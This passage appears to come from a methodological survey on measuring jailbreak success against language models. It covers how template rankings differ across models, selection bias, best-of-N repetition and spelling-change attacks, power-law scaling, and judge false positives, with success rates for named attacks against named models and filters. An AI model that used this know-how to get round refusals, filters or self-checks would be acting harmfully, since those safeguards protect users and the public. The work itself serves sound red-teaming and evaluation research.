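| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 99% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 62% | 8% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 100% | 56% | 52% |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 88% | 61% | 54% |

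AIM was the best of the three templates on six models, so the ranking carries over to some extent. But the two versions of Developer Mode swapped ranks between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Devmoderanti raised the success rate from 44% to 73% on GPT-3.5 but lowered it from 38% to 8% on GPT-4.

On the three Llama models, every template did worse than no template. These models answered many of the milder requests in the set until a template was added. Llama 3.1, for example, complied with all ten requests about adult content when they were sent on their own, and with none of them inside any of the three templates. Chu and colleagues think that the models' safeguards react to the template as well as to the request. A tester who used only AIM would have found that Llama 3 refused every request, although it complied with 39% of the same requests sent without a template.

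The most successful attack also varied by model when Chu and colleagues included all 17 attacks. An automated search that starts from a handwritten template came first or joint first on seven models, but PAIR did best on GPT-4 and AIM on PaLM 2. Translating requests into Zulu succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 1% of the time on PaLM 2. Part of this gap probably comes from how well each model reads Zulu, since a model can't answer a request it doesn't understand.

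These are mostly older models, and the attacks did not all get the same number of tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar pattern with eight attacks and 50 requests from AdvBench. With Qwen3-30B as judge, a fixed science-fiction template called DeepInception was the most successful attack on Llama 2 (30%) and Qwen3-8B (50%). It scored 32% on Vicuna, but six of the other seven attacks did better there. The most successful attack on Vicuna, at 100%, was a set of persuasive rewordings that got five responses per request, while DeepInception got one, so the exact ranking is doubtful.

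Results on more recent models vary at least as much. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from the papers describing them, then ran the attacks on ten models with AdvBench requests and a single judge. Against GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the average success rate was 29.5%, but six attacks never succeeded and one reached 94%. That attack scored 0% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model also from OpenAI, and 100% on Qwen3-14B.

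A low average can hide attacks that work well. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the 30 attacks scored zero and the mean was 9%, the lowest of any model in the study. But an attack that makes the model reconstruct the request in several steps succeeded 82% of the time, and one that places the request in a crime report succeeded 51%. Most testers who tried only one of the 30 attacks, picked at random, would have concluded that the model was very hard to break.

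Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks by how they present the request. Attacks that write it as code, a database query or another structured format had an average success rate of 65% on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-OSS-120B. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper, including the number of tries, so a difference between two attacks on the same model may come partly from one having more tries. The very large differences between models under the same attack are more reliable.

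### Picking the winner on the requests you report

Because the best template varies, many testers try several on the target and report the highest score. That score is biased upward if they use the same requests to choose the template and to score it. Each score depends partly on luck, since a template may happen to suit the particular requests in the test, and the highest score is likely to owe more to luck than the others.

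In symbols, let $p_j$ be the rate at which template $j$ would succeed over a very large number of requests of the same kind, and $\hat p_j$ its rate in the test. Each $\hat p_j$ is right on average, but the largest of them is too high on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \hat p_j\big]\;\ge\;\max_j p_j.$$

Suppose ten templates all have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester tries each on 100 requests. The standard error of each score is 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, although it is no better than the others. With three templates, the best will average about 54%. This overestimate grows with the number of templates and shrinks with the number of requests. It is also smaller when the templates tend to succeed on the same requests, because their scores then rise and fall together.

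Variant sensitivity has the same problem because its formula includes the best score. The ten identical templates above would have a measured sensitivity of about 0.13, although the true value is zero. PAIR's templates had a sensitivity of 0.07 on Qwen at two rounds, which is about what three equally good templates would produce by chance. The authority template's 14-point lead over the runner-up on Mistral at three rounds is unlikely to be entirely due to chance.

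Luck is a more likely explanation for Qwen's top score in the encoding experiment. Five of the six plain-text variants scored between 33% and 39% on that model. The variant with six practice examples scored 52%, which became the model's headline figure. There is no obvious reason why six examples should work so much better than four or eight. If Maple and colleagues had tried the same variant on another 100 requests, its score would probably have been closer to the others.

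The remedy is to pick the best template on one set of requests and report its score on a held-out set that was not used to choose it. In the example with ten identical templates, the winner would then score 50% on average, which is its true success rate. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* does this with 70 templates, and includes a case where the winner on a small, deliberately misleading sample succeeded on only 5% of the held-out requests.

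Holding requests back makes the results less precise, because each set is smaller than the whole. Splitting 100 requests in half raises the standard error for a 50% success rate from 5 points to about 7. The tester can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two held-out scores. But the tester may end up choosing a different template on each half, and the average then describes the method of choosing more than any one template. The two sets also need to differ in substance. If near-copies of the same request end up in both, as could easily happen with AdvBench's 24 requests about bombs, the held-out score will still be too high.

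Testers avoid this problem if they choose a template before seeing results, or if they report every template's score and make no claim about the winner. Held-out requests also only guard against a template winning by chance on the particular requests tested. On GPT-3.5, AIM would beat the two Developer Mode templates on almost any split of the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used, but it would still score 0% on Llama 3.

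## Does a varied set of prompts succeed through variety or through extra attempts?

A tester who tries several templates on each request also makes more attempts on it. In the PAIR experiment on Mistral, the rise from 69% with the best template to 88% with all three could come from their variety, the extra attempts, or both. To separate the two effects, it helps to first work out what repetition does by itself.

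### One prompt, many attempts

Suppose a tester sends the same attack prompt $K$ times, each time in a new conversation, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack prompt that succeeds with probability $p=0.01$ per attempt will usually look like a failure if it is tried only once. But its chance of at least one success is 39% after 50 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392.

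The requests in a test rarely all have the same chance of success. If request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ at each attempt, the expected best-of-$K$ ASR is the average

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big],$$

which depends on how the chances are spread across requests as well as on their mean. Imagine two models that both have a one-shot ASR of 20%. On the first, every request has a 20% chance at each attempt. On the second, a fifth of the requests succeed every time and the rest never do. After 49 attempts per request, the ASR is practically 100% on the first model and still 20% on the second.

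For a given one-shot attack success rate (ASR), the best-of-$K$ ASR is highest when all requests have the same chance of success and lowest when each request succeeds either always or never. A tester therefore can't calculate the best-of-$K$ ASR from the one-shot ASR alone.

### 392 attempts against one

A 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues shows how much the number of attempts can matter. Their attack, generation exploitation, varies the temperature and other settings that affect randomness, and uses no template. They took eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the request counted as broken if the judge also found that response harmful. They ran GCG, the optimisation attack, for 500 search steps per request and took one response to the final attack prompt. On the 13B version of Llama 2, their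 attack broke 89% of requests and GCG broke 31%, and they concluded that theirs was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues object that the two scores estimate different things. They use the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity in the wider population that a measured figure is meant to estimate. For an ASR, the population is all the requests of the kind the tester cares about, and the estimand is the probability that the attack breaks a request drawn from it, under a stated rule for attempts. For GCG this was the chance that one response succeeds, and for generation exploitation it was roughly the chance that at least one of 392 does. Testing more requests would make both scores more precise, but they would still estimate different quantities.

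They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Medical researchers would not accept that comparison, however many patients took part. A fairer test would give GCG 392 tries too, using the attack prompts it produces before its final one.

Giving the attacks different numbers of attempts could be justified if both used the same total computation, since 500 steps of optimisation take far more computation than generating one response. The comparison would then show what each attack achieves with a given amount of computation.

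Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment to test whether the settings themselves made Llama 2 more vulnerable. They used the same 100 requests and collected 49 responses at each setting to calculate the one-shot and best-of-49 ASR for each one. On the 13B model, the one-shot ASR stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR rose as the settings became more random.

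The reason is that the chance of success varied between requests. With little randomness, most requests succeeded nearly always or nearly never, as on the second imaginary model. More randomness lowered the chance for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to something small. The average hardly changed, but with a small chance on each attempt, the chance of at least one success grows quickly over 49 attempts. On the 7B version of Llama 2, the one-shot ASR rose with temperature, so the settings also had a direct effect there.

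The same team took the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 attacks and sampled 50 responses to each, with no template and at a temperature of 2.0. This succeeded on 83% of the requests. (The run used the 7B model according to the main text, but the 13B model according to the appendix.) The strongest of the 17 attacks had reached 88% on Llama 2, also with about 50 tries per request, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

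The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Llama 2's 31% baseline also suggests that the requests were easy. Even so, a best-of-50 score for a template is hard to interpret unless the tester also sends the bare request 50 times. Repetition is a special case of union coverage in which every "template" leaves the request unchanged.

### What small changes of wording add

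*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that combines repetition with a simple kind of variety. A program randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends the result, and repeats with new changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the program reaches $N$ attempts. The team used 159 requests from HarmBench and checked by hand the responses their judge flagged.

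With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. With 100 attempts, it succeeded on 50% and 41%, respectively. When each request was sent to Sonnet once, unchanged, only 0.6% succeeded.

The jump from 0.6% to 78% reflects both the changed wording and the 10,000 attempts. To separate the two effects, the team also sent each unchanged request 500 times at a temperature of 1 and compared the results with those of 500 attempts that each used new random changes.

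| Target | Unchanged request, 500 attempts | Randomly changed request, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | about 19% | 68% |

The middle column is calculated from the improvement ratios in the paper. The paper's text gives the 56% figure for GPT-4o and the 68% figure for Sonnet, but this fits badly with its results at 100 and 10,000 attempts. The table therefore reverses the two, on the assumption that the names were swapped.

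Most of the attack's success on these models came from the changed wording, since the same number of attempts without it achieved much less. The changes also worked at temperature zero, which removes almost all of the models' own randomness. The attack success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Changing the input can therefore largely replace randomness in the output as a way to give each attempt a new chance of success.

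This variety is limited. Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns in which changes worked on which requests and found none, and many successful prompts failed when the researchers sent them again. They conclude that the attack benefits from random variation in general and that no particular change is especially effective. A set of templates could offer more if each template suits certain requests.

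Plain repetition did much worse here than in the Llama 2 experiment, where 50 attempts broke 83% of requests. The models were different and the temperature was lower, but the requests probably matter too. HarmBench has fewer mild requests than the set of 160, and repetition achieves little when each attempt has almost no chance of success.

### Does success follow a power law?

Hughes and colleagues also claimed that the ASR grows with the number of attempts in a predictable way, close to a power law:

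$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}.$$

When most requests are broken, the left-hand side is close to the share that remains unbroken, so under the law each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by roughly the same number. For GPT-4o, the results at 100 and 10,000 attempts (50% and 89%) give $b\approx 0.39$, so ten times as many attempts divide the left-hand side by about 2.4. The same curve predicts 69% at 500 attempts, close to the 68% in the table.

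A law like this would let a tester estimate the effect of a large attack from a small one. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the team forecast the attack success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

If every request had the same chance $p$ of breaking on each attempt, the share still unbroken after $N$ attempts would be $(1-p)^N$, which falls much faster than a power law. The actual decline is slower because requests differ in difficulty, so the easy ones break early and the harder ones remain. Requests that needed many attempts on one model also tended to need many on another, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the mix of requests in the benchmark as well as on the model.

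In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. Biroli models the logarithm of a request's chance of success as roughly following a bell curve across requests. Extremely hard requests are then too rare to sustain a power law, and the exponent $b$ rises slowly as attempts increase. In tests on small Qwen models, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

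The new curve also gave better forecasts. Biroli fitted it to data from 100 variants of each request and predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after 10,000 variants. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for an earlier method that assumes a power law.

The early part of the rise is weak evidence against the 2024 claim. Biroli measures the exponent of the unbroken share, while the original law uses $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$, and the two differ a lot when few requests are broken. The unbroken share can't exceed 100%, so its exponent has to start near zero whichever law holds. The continued rise at hundreds of attempts is harder to explain this way.

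Biroli used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly added random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, although a smaller test with changed characters gave similar results. The findings therefore don't show directly how the large commercial models in the 2024 study would behave. But the 2024 data hint at the same pattern, because the curve for GPT-4o bends away from the fitted line and the forecasts for the weakest models were too low. A power law seems to be a usable approximation over a tenfold increase in attempts, but beyond that it may underestimate what an attacker can achieve.

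Halder and colleagues (2026) reported that after very many attempts the power law gives way to a faster, exponential decline, but Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in a benchmark. Once the hardest request dominates what is left, the curve follows that request's own $(1-p)^N$, so the end of the curve reflects that request more than the model. On the smallest Qwen model, with 400 requests and a lenient judge, this happened after only about 100 attempts.

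Biroli's framework also separates two ways to spend attempts. Let $p_{ia}$ be the chance that variant $a$ of request $i$ succeeds. If the tester draws $V$ random variants and sends each $R$ times, the expected ASR is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(V,R)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\big[\operatorname{mean}_a (1-p_{ia})^R\big]^V\Big).$$

When $R$ is small, repeating a variant once more adds about as much as trying a new one. Later repeats add less, because a variant that has failed many times is probably poor. In the fitted model, this drop begins at around 2 repeats for Llama-3.1-8B and 15 for Gemma-2-9B. This agrees with the 2024 comparison, in which 500 repeats of one wording achieved far less than 500 different wordings.

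### Attempts that are not really different

A tester who wants the ASR at several values of $N$ doesn't need a new experiment for each. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, store $M$ attempts per request and calculate the rest. If $k_i$ of the $M$ attempts on request $i$ succeeded, the probability that a random selection of $N$ of them includes at least one success is exactly

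$$1-\binom{M-k_i}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. With 5 successes among 100 stored attempts, a selection of 10 has a 42% chance of including at least one success. Averaging this probability over requests gives the ASR at $N$.

The formula treats each request separately, so it accounts for differences in difficulty. For example, random spelling changes succeeded in 11.3% of single attempts on Llama-3.1-8B. If every request had the same 11.3% chance, 100 attempts per request would have succeeded on practically all of them, but they succeeded on 89%.

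The formula gives a number even when the stored attempts are copies of one another. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own tests. One of their attacks places the request in a code-completion task, using a template that produces the same text every time, and they had set the target's temperature to zero. The 100 "attempts" on each request therefore differed only through tiny numerical effects in the software that ran the model. The problem affected six of the 18 test conditions in that round, and some earlier rounds too. The team raised the temperature to 1 and reran everything.

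Reading the responses would not have revealed the problem, since each one looked normal. The team recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, then reporting the median across requests. In their repaired main tests, this figure was between 0.97 and 1. A low value is a reason to investigate, but it can have a harmless cause, such as a filter that returns the same refusal every time it blocks an attack prompt.

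A high value doesn't prove that the variety is useful, either. The team sent 100 misspelt versions and 100 paraphrases of each of 100 requests through two filters. At least one misspelt version got past the first filter for 93 requests, and at least one paraphrase did for 67. For the second filter, the figures were 53 and 86. Both sets contained about 100 different texts per request, but each filter was more vulnerable to a different kind of change.

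### The same number of attempts on one template and on many

Testers can separate the effect of variety from that of repetition by holding the number of attempts fixed. For each request, they make $K$ attempts with one template and another $K$ spread over several templates, then compare the results.

Suppose templates A and B each have a 20% chance of success per attempt on half of the requests and no chance on the other half. The table gives the expected ASR in two cases.

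| | A, 10 attempts | A and B, 5 attempts each | A and B, 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B work on the same requests | 45% | 45% | 49% |
| A and B work on different requests | 45% | 67% | 89% |

At equal attempts, adding template B does not raise the ASR in the first case, but raises it from 45% to 67% in the second. Doubling the number of attempts then raises the second case's ASR to 89%. If the tester compares only the first column with the last, B appears to help in both cases.

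The choice of the single template also matters. Suppose there are $m$ templates with $K/m$ attempts each, and template $j$ succeeds on a given request with probability $p_j$. The probability that every attempt fails is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)^{K/m}=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)^{K}\right)^{1/m}.$$

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the failure rates that the templates would have if each got all $K$ attempts. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so the mixed set always does at least as well as single templates do on average. Beating that average is therefore no evidence that the templates complement each other. The useful comparison is with the best single template, chosen on separate requests.

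A tester who has stored enough attempts for every template can calculate both results without running the model again. For the mixed set, the tester uses Zhang and colleagues' formula to find the chance that all of a template's attempts in the set fail, then multiplies these chances across templates to get the chance that the whole set fails.

Zhang and colleagues ran a control of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 requests and 100 attempts per request in every condition. They varied the wording of the request, with and without the code template around it. They tested the model without a defence, with a filter that screens each attack prompt first, and with SAGE, a self-check that instructs the model to assess the request before answering.

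| What the tester sent | No defence | Filter | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same plain request 100 times | 52% | 5% | 7% |
| 100 versions with random spelling changes | 89% | 16% | 3% |
| 100 paraphrases | 69% | 52% | not tested |
| The same request in the code template 100 times | 95% | 13% | 67% |
| 100 paraphrases in the code template | 99% | 57% | 74% |

Without a defence, repetition alone succeeded on 52% of requests. Paraphrasing added 17 points and spelling changes added 37. The code template with one fixed wording reached 95%, so in this case a single strong template worked better than a hundred wordings of a plain request, and further variety could add at most 5 points.

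The result was the opposite with the filter, which checks the attack prompt before the model receives it and nearly always makes the same decision on the same text. When the team repeated the code prompt 100 times, the filter blocked every attempt for 86 requests and let every attempt through for 10, so repeating the same text rarely helped. Paraphrasing the request inside the template raised the ASR from 13% to 57%, an increase of 44 points (95% interval 34 to 54).

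With the self-check, variety had no clear effect. The interval for the increase from 67% to 74% runs from −2 to 16 points. The target model classifies the request as harmful or not with the same randomness as the rest of its answer, so sending the same text again can produce a different classification. In a separate run with the fixed code prompt, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the ASR under the self-check from 59% to 16%. Without a defence, the ASR fell only from 96% to 83%.

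These results suggest that repeating a prompt works when the system's response to it varies randomly between attempts, and that varied prompts are needed when the response stays the same. The evidence comes mainly from small open models and a few defences. The control also varied the wording of requests, so it doesn't measure what a tester would gain from several templates built on different ideas, such as role play and an appeal to authority.

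The PAIR experiment used templates of that sort but had no matched control. Its authority template alone broke 69% of requests on Mistral. If that template broke the same requests every time, running it in three streams would still break 69%. If every request had an independent 69% chance of being broken in each stream, three streams would break $1-0.31^3$, or 97%. The three templates together broke 88%, which is between these limits, so extra attempts might explain all of the gain or none of it.

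## Do more prompts also produce more false successes?

A test that counts a request as broken if any attempt passes the judge also collects the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model answers every attempt harmlessly and the judge wrongly passes 2% of the answers. With one attempt per request, the tester reports an ASR of about 2%. With 50 attempts, if the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmless answer passes is

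$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}=0.64.$$

The tester would then report that 64% of requests broke, although the model never complied.

An error rate of 2% is low for current judges. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, checked its judge against 600 human-labelled examples. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless responses as successful attacks and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two human-labelled sets of responses. The most accurate judge wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. The group of judges used in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* flagged 37.9% of the responses that people considered safe. These rates depend on the responses as well as the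 judge, because a plain refusal is much easier to recognise than a vague or garbled answer.

The 64% figure also depends on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent. If a judge instead wrongly marks every response to 2% of the requests as a success, and no response to the others, the ASR stays at 2% however many attempts the tester makes. Real judges fall between these two cases because they tend to repeat a mistake on similar answers. For an average error rate of 2%, 64% is therefore close to the worst case, unless the attack uses the judge to guide its search.

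### How judge errors distort a comparison

Two rates describe a judge's accuracy. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it passes. If $\alpha$ is the true one-shot success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

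They use it to compare two models that are equally vulnerable, each with a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from either model, yet it reports a rate of 60% for the first and 46% for the second. These numbers imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second. The judge makes as many mistakes on one model as on the other, but more of them are false successes on the first.

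Something similar happens with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a jailbreak had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. When scored by a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

The formula extends to $K$ attempts. If request $i$ really succeeds with probability $p_i$ at each attempt, and the errors are independent and equally likely on every request, the expected best-of-$K$ ASR is

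$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-\big(1-\mathrm{TPR}\,p_i-\mathrm{FPR}(1-p_i)\big)^K\Big].$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 20 have a 10% chance of success per attempt and 80 never succeed. With the error rates of FAR.AI's judge, the reported one-shot ASR is about 4%, while the true figure is 2%. After 50 attempts per request, the true figure is 20% and the reported one is 75%. Missed successes hardly matter by then, because a request that can succeed usually does so several times and the judge needs to detect only one. But false successes keep accumulating on the 80 requests that never succeed.

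### What people find among the responses a judge has passed

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. One attack used the random spelling changes of Hughes and colleagues, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. A version of the StrongREJECT judge picked out the apparent successes, and people rated 6,642 of them from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

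By the published counts, only 1,437 of the responses, or 22%, were harmful. The paper labels 78% of responses harmful and 22% harmless, but it also reports that high ratings were rarer than low ones, which fits the counts. The attacks contributed different numbers of responses, so 22% isn't the rate for any particular attack.

The team corrected the attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of responses the judge counted as successes that people also rated harmful. In one comparison, the spelling attack had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. This doesn't overturn the results Hughes and colleagues published, because they read the flagged responses themselves, but testers who skip that step can misjudge which attack works best.

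The team also recommends collecting several passed responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of passed responses are really harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that a request has produced at least one really harmful response is 30% with one passed response and 83% with five. The true gain is probably smaller, because a judge that wrongly passes one response to a request may well wrongly pass the next.

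Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. One judge had already counted all of these responses as successes, so the test leaves out the easy refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. The result still suggests that adding a second judge does little to catch the first one's mistakes. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human ratings.

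An attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, as one of the five did, can produce more false successes. The search may move towards answers that the judge wrongly passes, rather than finding them only by chance. The team found that people did not rate responses from later stages of the attacks as more harmful. This is only weak evidence that the scores steered the search towards such answers, because people rated only responses that the judge had passed, which excluded the early refusals.

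### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues, who found that the ranking of eight attacks changed from one model to another, also judged each attack in three ways, using 50 AdvBench requests on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. The first judge is keyword matching, which only checks for refusal phrases. The second is a classifier from the 2023 study of generation exploitation, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, which gives each response a risk score. The third is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which scores responses using StrongREJECT's written criteria and counts those above 0.5 as successful attacks.

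The table gives the average ASR over the three models, calculated from the published results. The second column shows how many responses per request were candidates for the final judgement.

| Attack | Responses | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
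| Persuasive rewordings (PAP) | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Science-fiction template (DeepInception) | 1 | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Harmful example answers in the prompt | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first when keyword matching measures success and last when the Qwen3 judge does. It translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the answers back into English. The team read the 50 final Vicuna responses that the classifier's scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request into English, apparently because Vicuna treated translation as the task. Such an answer passes the keyword test but gives an attacker nothing. This is consistent with earlier work in which Souly's team failed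 to get useful answers from GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic.

The classifier passed most of the translation results but none of the science-fiction ones, while the Qwen3 judge passed almost none of the translations but over a third of the science-fiction results. A difference in strictness therefore can't fully explain the gap. Either judge could be wrong about the science fiction, and there is no way to tell without human labels for those responses.

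The table also hints that false successes accumulate as an attack gets more responses. Under keyword matching, the four attacks with several candidate responses average 84% success, and the four with one response average 52%. Under the Qwen3 judge, the averages are 25% and 29%, so the advantage disappears. This would be expected if extra responses mainly gave the keyword test more chances to count a failed attack as a success. But the attacks differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

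The three procedures also combine responses differently. Keyword matching counts a request as broken if any candidate response passes. The classifier evaluates only one candidate, which a separate scoring model picks. The Qwen3 judge scores every candidate and keeps the highest score. The differences in the table therefore reflect the rules for selecting responses as well as the judges.

#### Changing the number of tries

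In a second experiment on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues kept the Qwen3 judge but changed how many tries two of the attacks had. The rewriting attack had originally scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and DeepInception had scored 32% with one response per request. With only one search of up to five rounds, rewriting fell to 16%, while DeepInception rose to 66% with five responses per request, reversing their order.

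Both attacks had at most five candidate responses in the new arrangement, but the rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of fewer responses from the effect of a narrower search. It also can't show how much of DeepInception's rise is real, since the judge had five chances to count a failed response as a success.

#### One hundred answers to an unchanged request

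In the third experiment, the team sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording, with no attack, at a temperature of 0.8. In the main experiment, which used one response per request, the ASR for these unmodified requests had been 0% by all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge.

Some of the answers that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. With enough attempts, a keyword test will pass an answer like this for every request, so its 100% success rate is weak evidence about the model. Even the 50% needs checking, because a judge that wrongly passed 0.7% of responses would report about 50% after 100 attempts per request on a model that never complied, if its errors were independent.

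One author therefore read through the responses and estimated that about 42% of requests had at least one real success. The paper calls this an informal estimate based on subjective criteria. If it is roughly right, most of the 50% reflects real successes, and Llama 2 does sometimes answer requests that it refuses when asked once. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out.

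#### How far the results can be trusted

The study covers 50 requests and three small open models. The team did not repeat the full experiment and does not claim that the differences are statistically significant. The 93-point gap on the translation attack is very unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller gaps in the table may be.

The larger weakness is that nobody validated the Qwen3 judge. The original StrongREJECT judge agreed well with people, but that doesn't show that another model following the same instructions would. Those instructions also tell the judge to give the higher score when in doubt, so it is "strict" only compared with keyword matching. On Vicuna, persuasive rewordings scored an average of 1.0, which means at least one response to each of the 50 requests got full marks for being specific and convincing. That seems too good to accept without a human check. Qwen3-30B also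 wrote those rewordings and guided the search in PAIR, so it was judging attacks it had helped construct.

The study is therefore strong evidence that the choice of judge can overturn a ranking of attacks, but much weaker evidence for the ranking under any one judge.

### When templates produce different kinds of answers

A tester who uses many templates collects stories, translations, program code and plain instructions, and a judge may be less accurate on some of these than on others. Let $f_j$ be the judge's false-positive rate on answers to template $j$, and let the tester make $K_j$ attempts with it. If the model never complies and the errors are independent, the chance that a request falsely counts as broken is

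$$1-\prod_{j}(1-f_j)^{K_j}.$$

Suppose the judge wrongly counts as successes 0.5% of answers to ordinary templates and 10% of answers to a translation template. Fifty attempts with one ordinary template produce at least one false success on 22% of requests. Ten attempts with each of four ordinary templates and the translation template raise that to 71%. The translation template alone would produce 65%, so a single badly judged template can account for most of the union coverage.

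False successes also affect comparisons that hold the number of attempts fixed, because 50 varied attempts can beat 50 identical ones just by producing answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Repeating one template may hide the problem, since the answers are similar and the judge tends to be right or wrong about all of them. The judge's mistakes on varied attempts are more independent, so the chance of at least one false success grows faster as attempts are added.

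*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of style alone. The researchers took 100 responses from JailbreakBench's human-labelled collection, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bullet-point list, a news report and a story. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the rewriting had kept the harmful content.

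The judges were less consistent. HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were written as stories. For WildGuard, another judge, the share missed rose from 2% to 12%. LLaMA Guard wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless responses when they were written as stories, up from 12%. That increase is three responses out of 50, while the increase for HarmBench's classifier is 12.

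Style can therefore raise or lower the measured ASR. HarmBench's classifier would probably underestimate the ASR of a template that asks for fiction, while LLaMA Guard might overestimate it. Harmless text around a harmful answer can have an even larger effect. When Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage to the end of each response, WildGuard missed every harmful one. A template whose answers mix harmless and harmful parts could look like a failure only because the classifier missed the harmful parts.

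The judges in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* have similar trouble with stories and with encoded or transformed answers. Its team left one of the 12 attacks out of the results because the judges couldn't score it reliably. Three of the eight models produced fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not, and MLCommons lists the judges' behaviour among the possible explanations.

### Checking the judge and the selection

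An overall accuracy figure can hide large errors on one template, so people need to label a sample of responses from each template. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and jailbreak method. The sample should include responses the judge rejected, because labeling only those it passed can find false successes but not successes the judge missed.

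With both error rates known, a tester can rearrange the formula for the expected one-shot ASR to estimate the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

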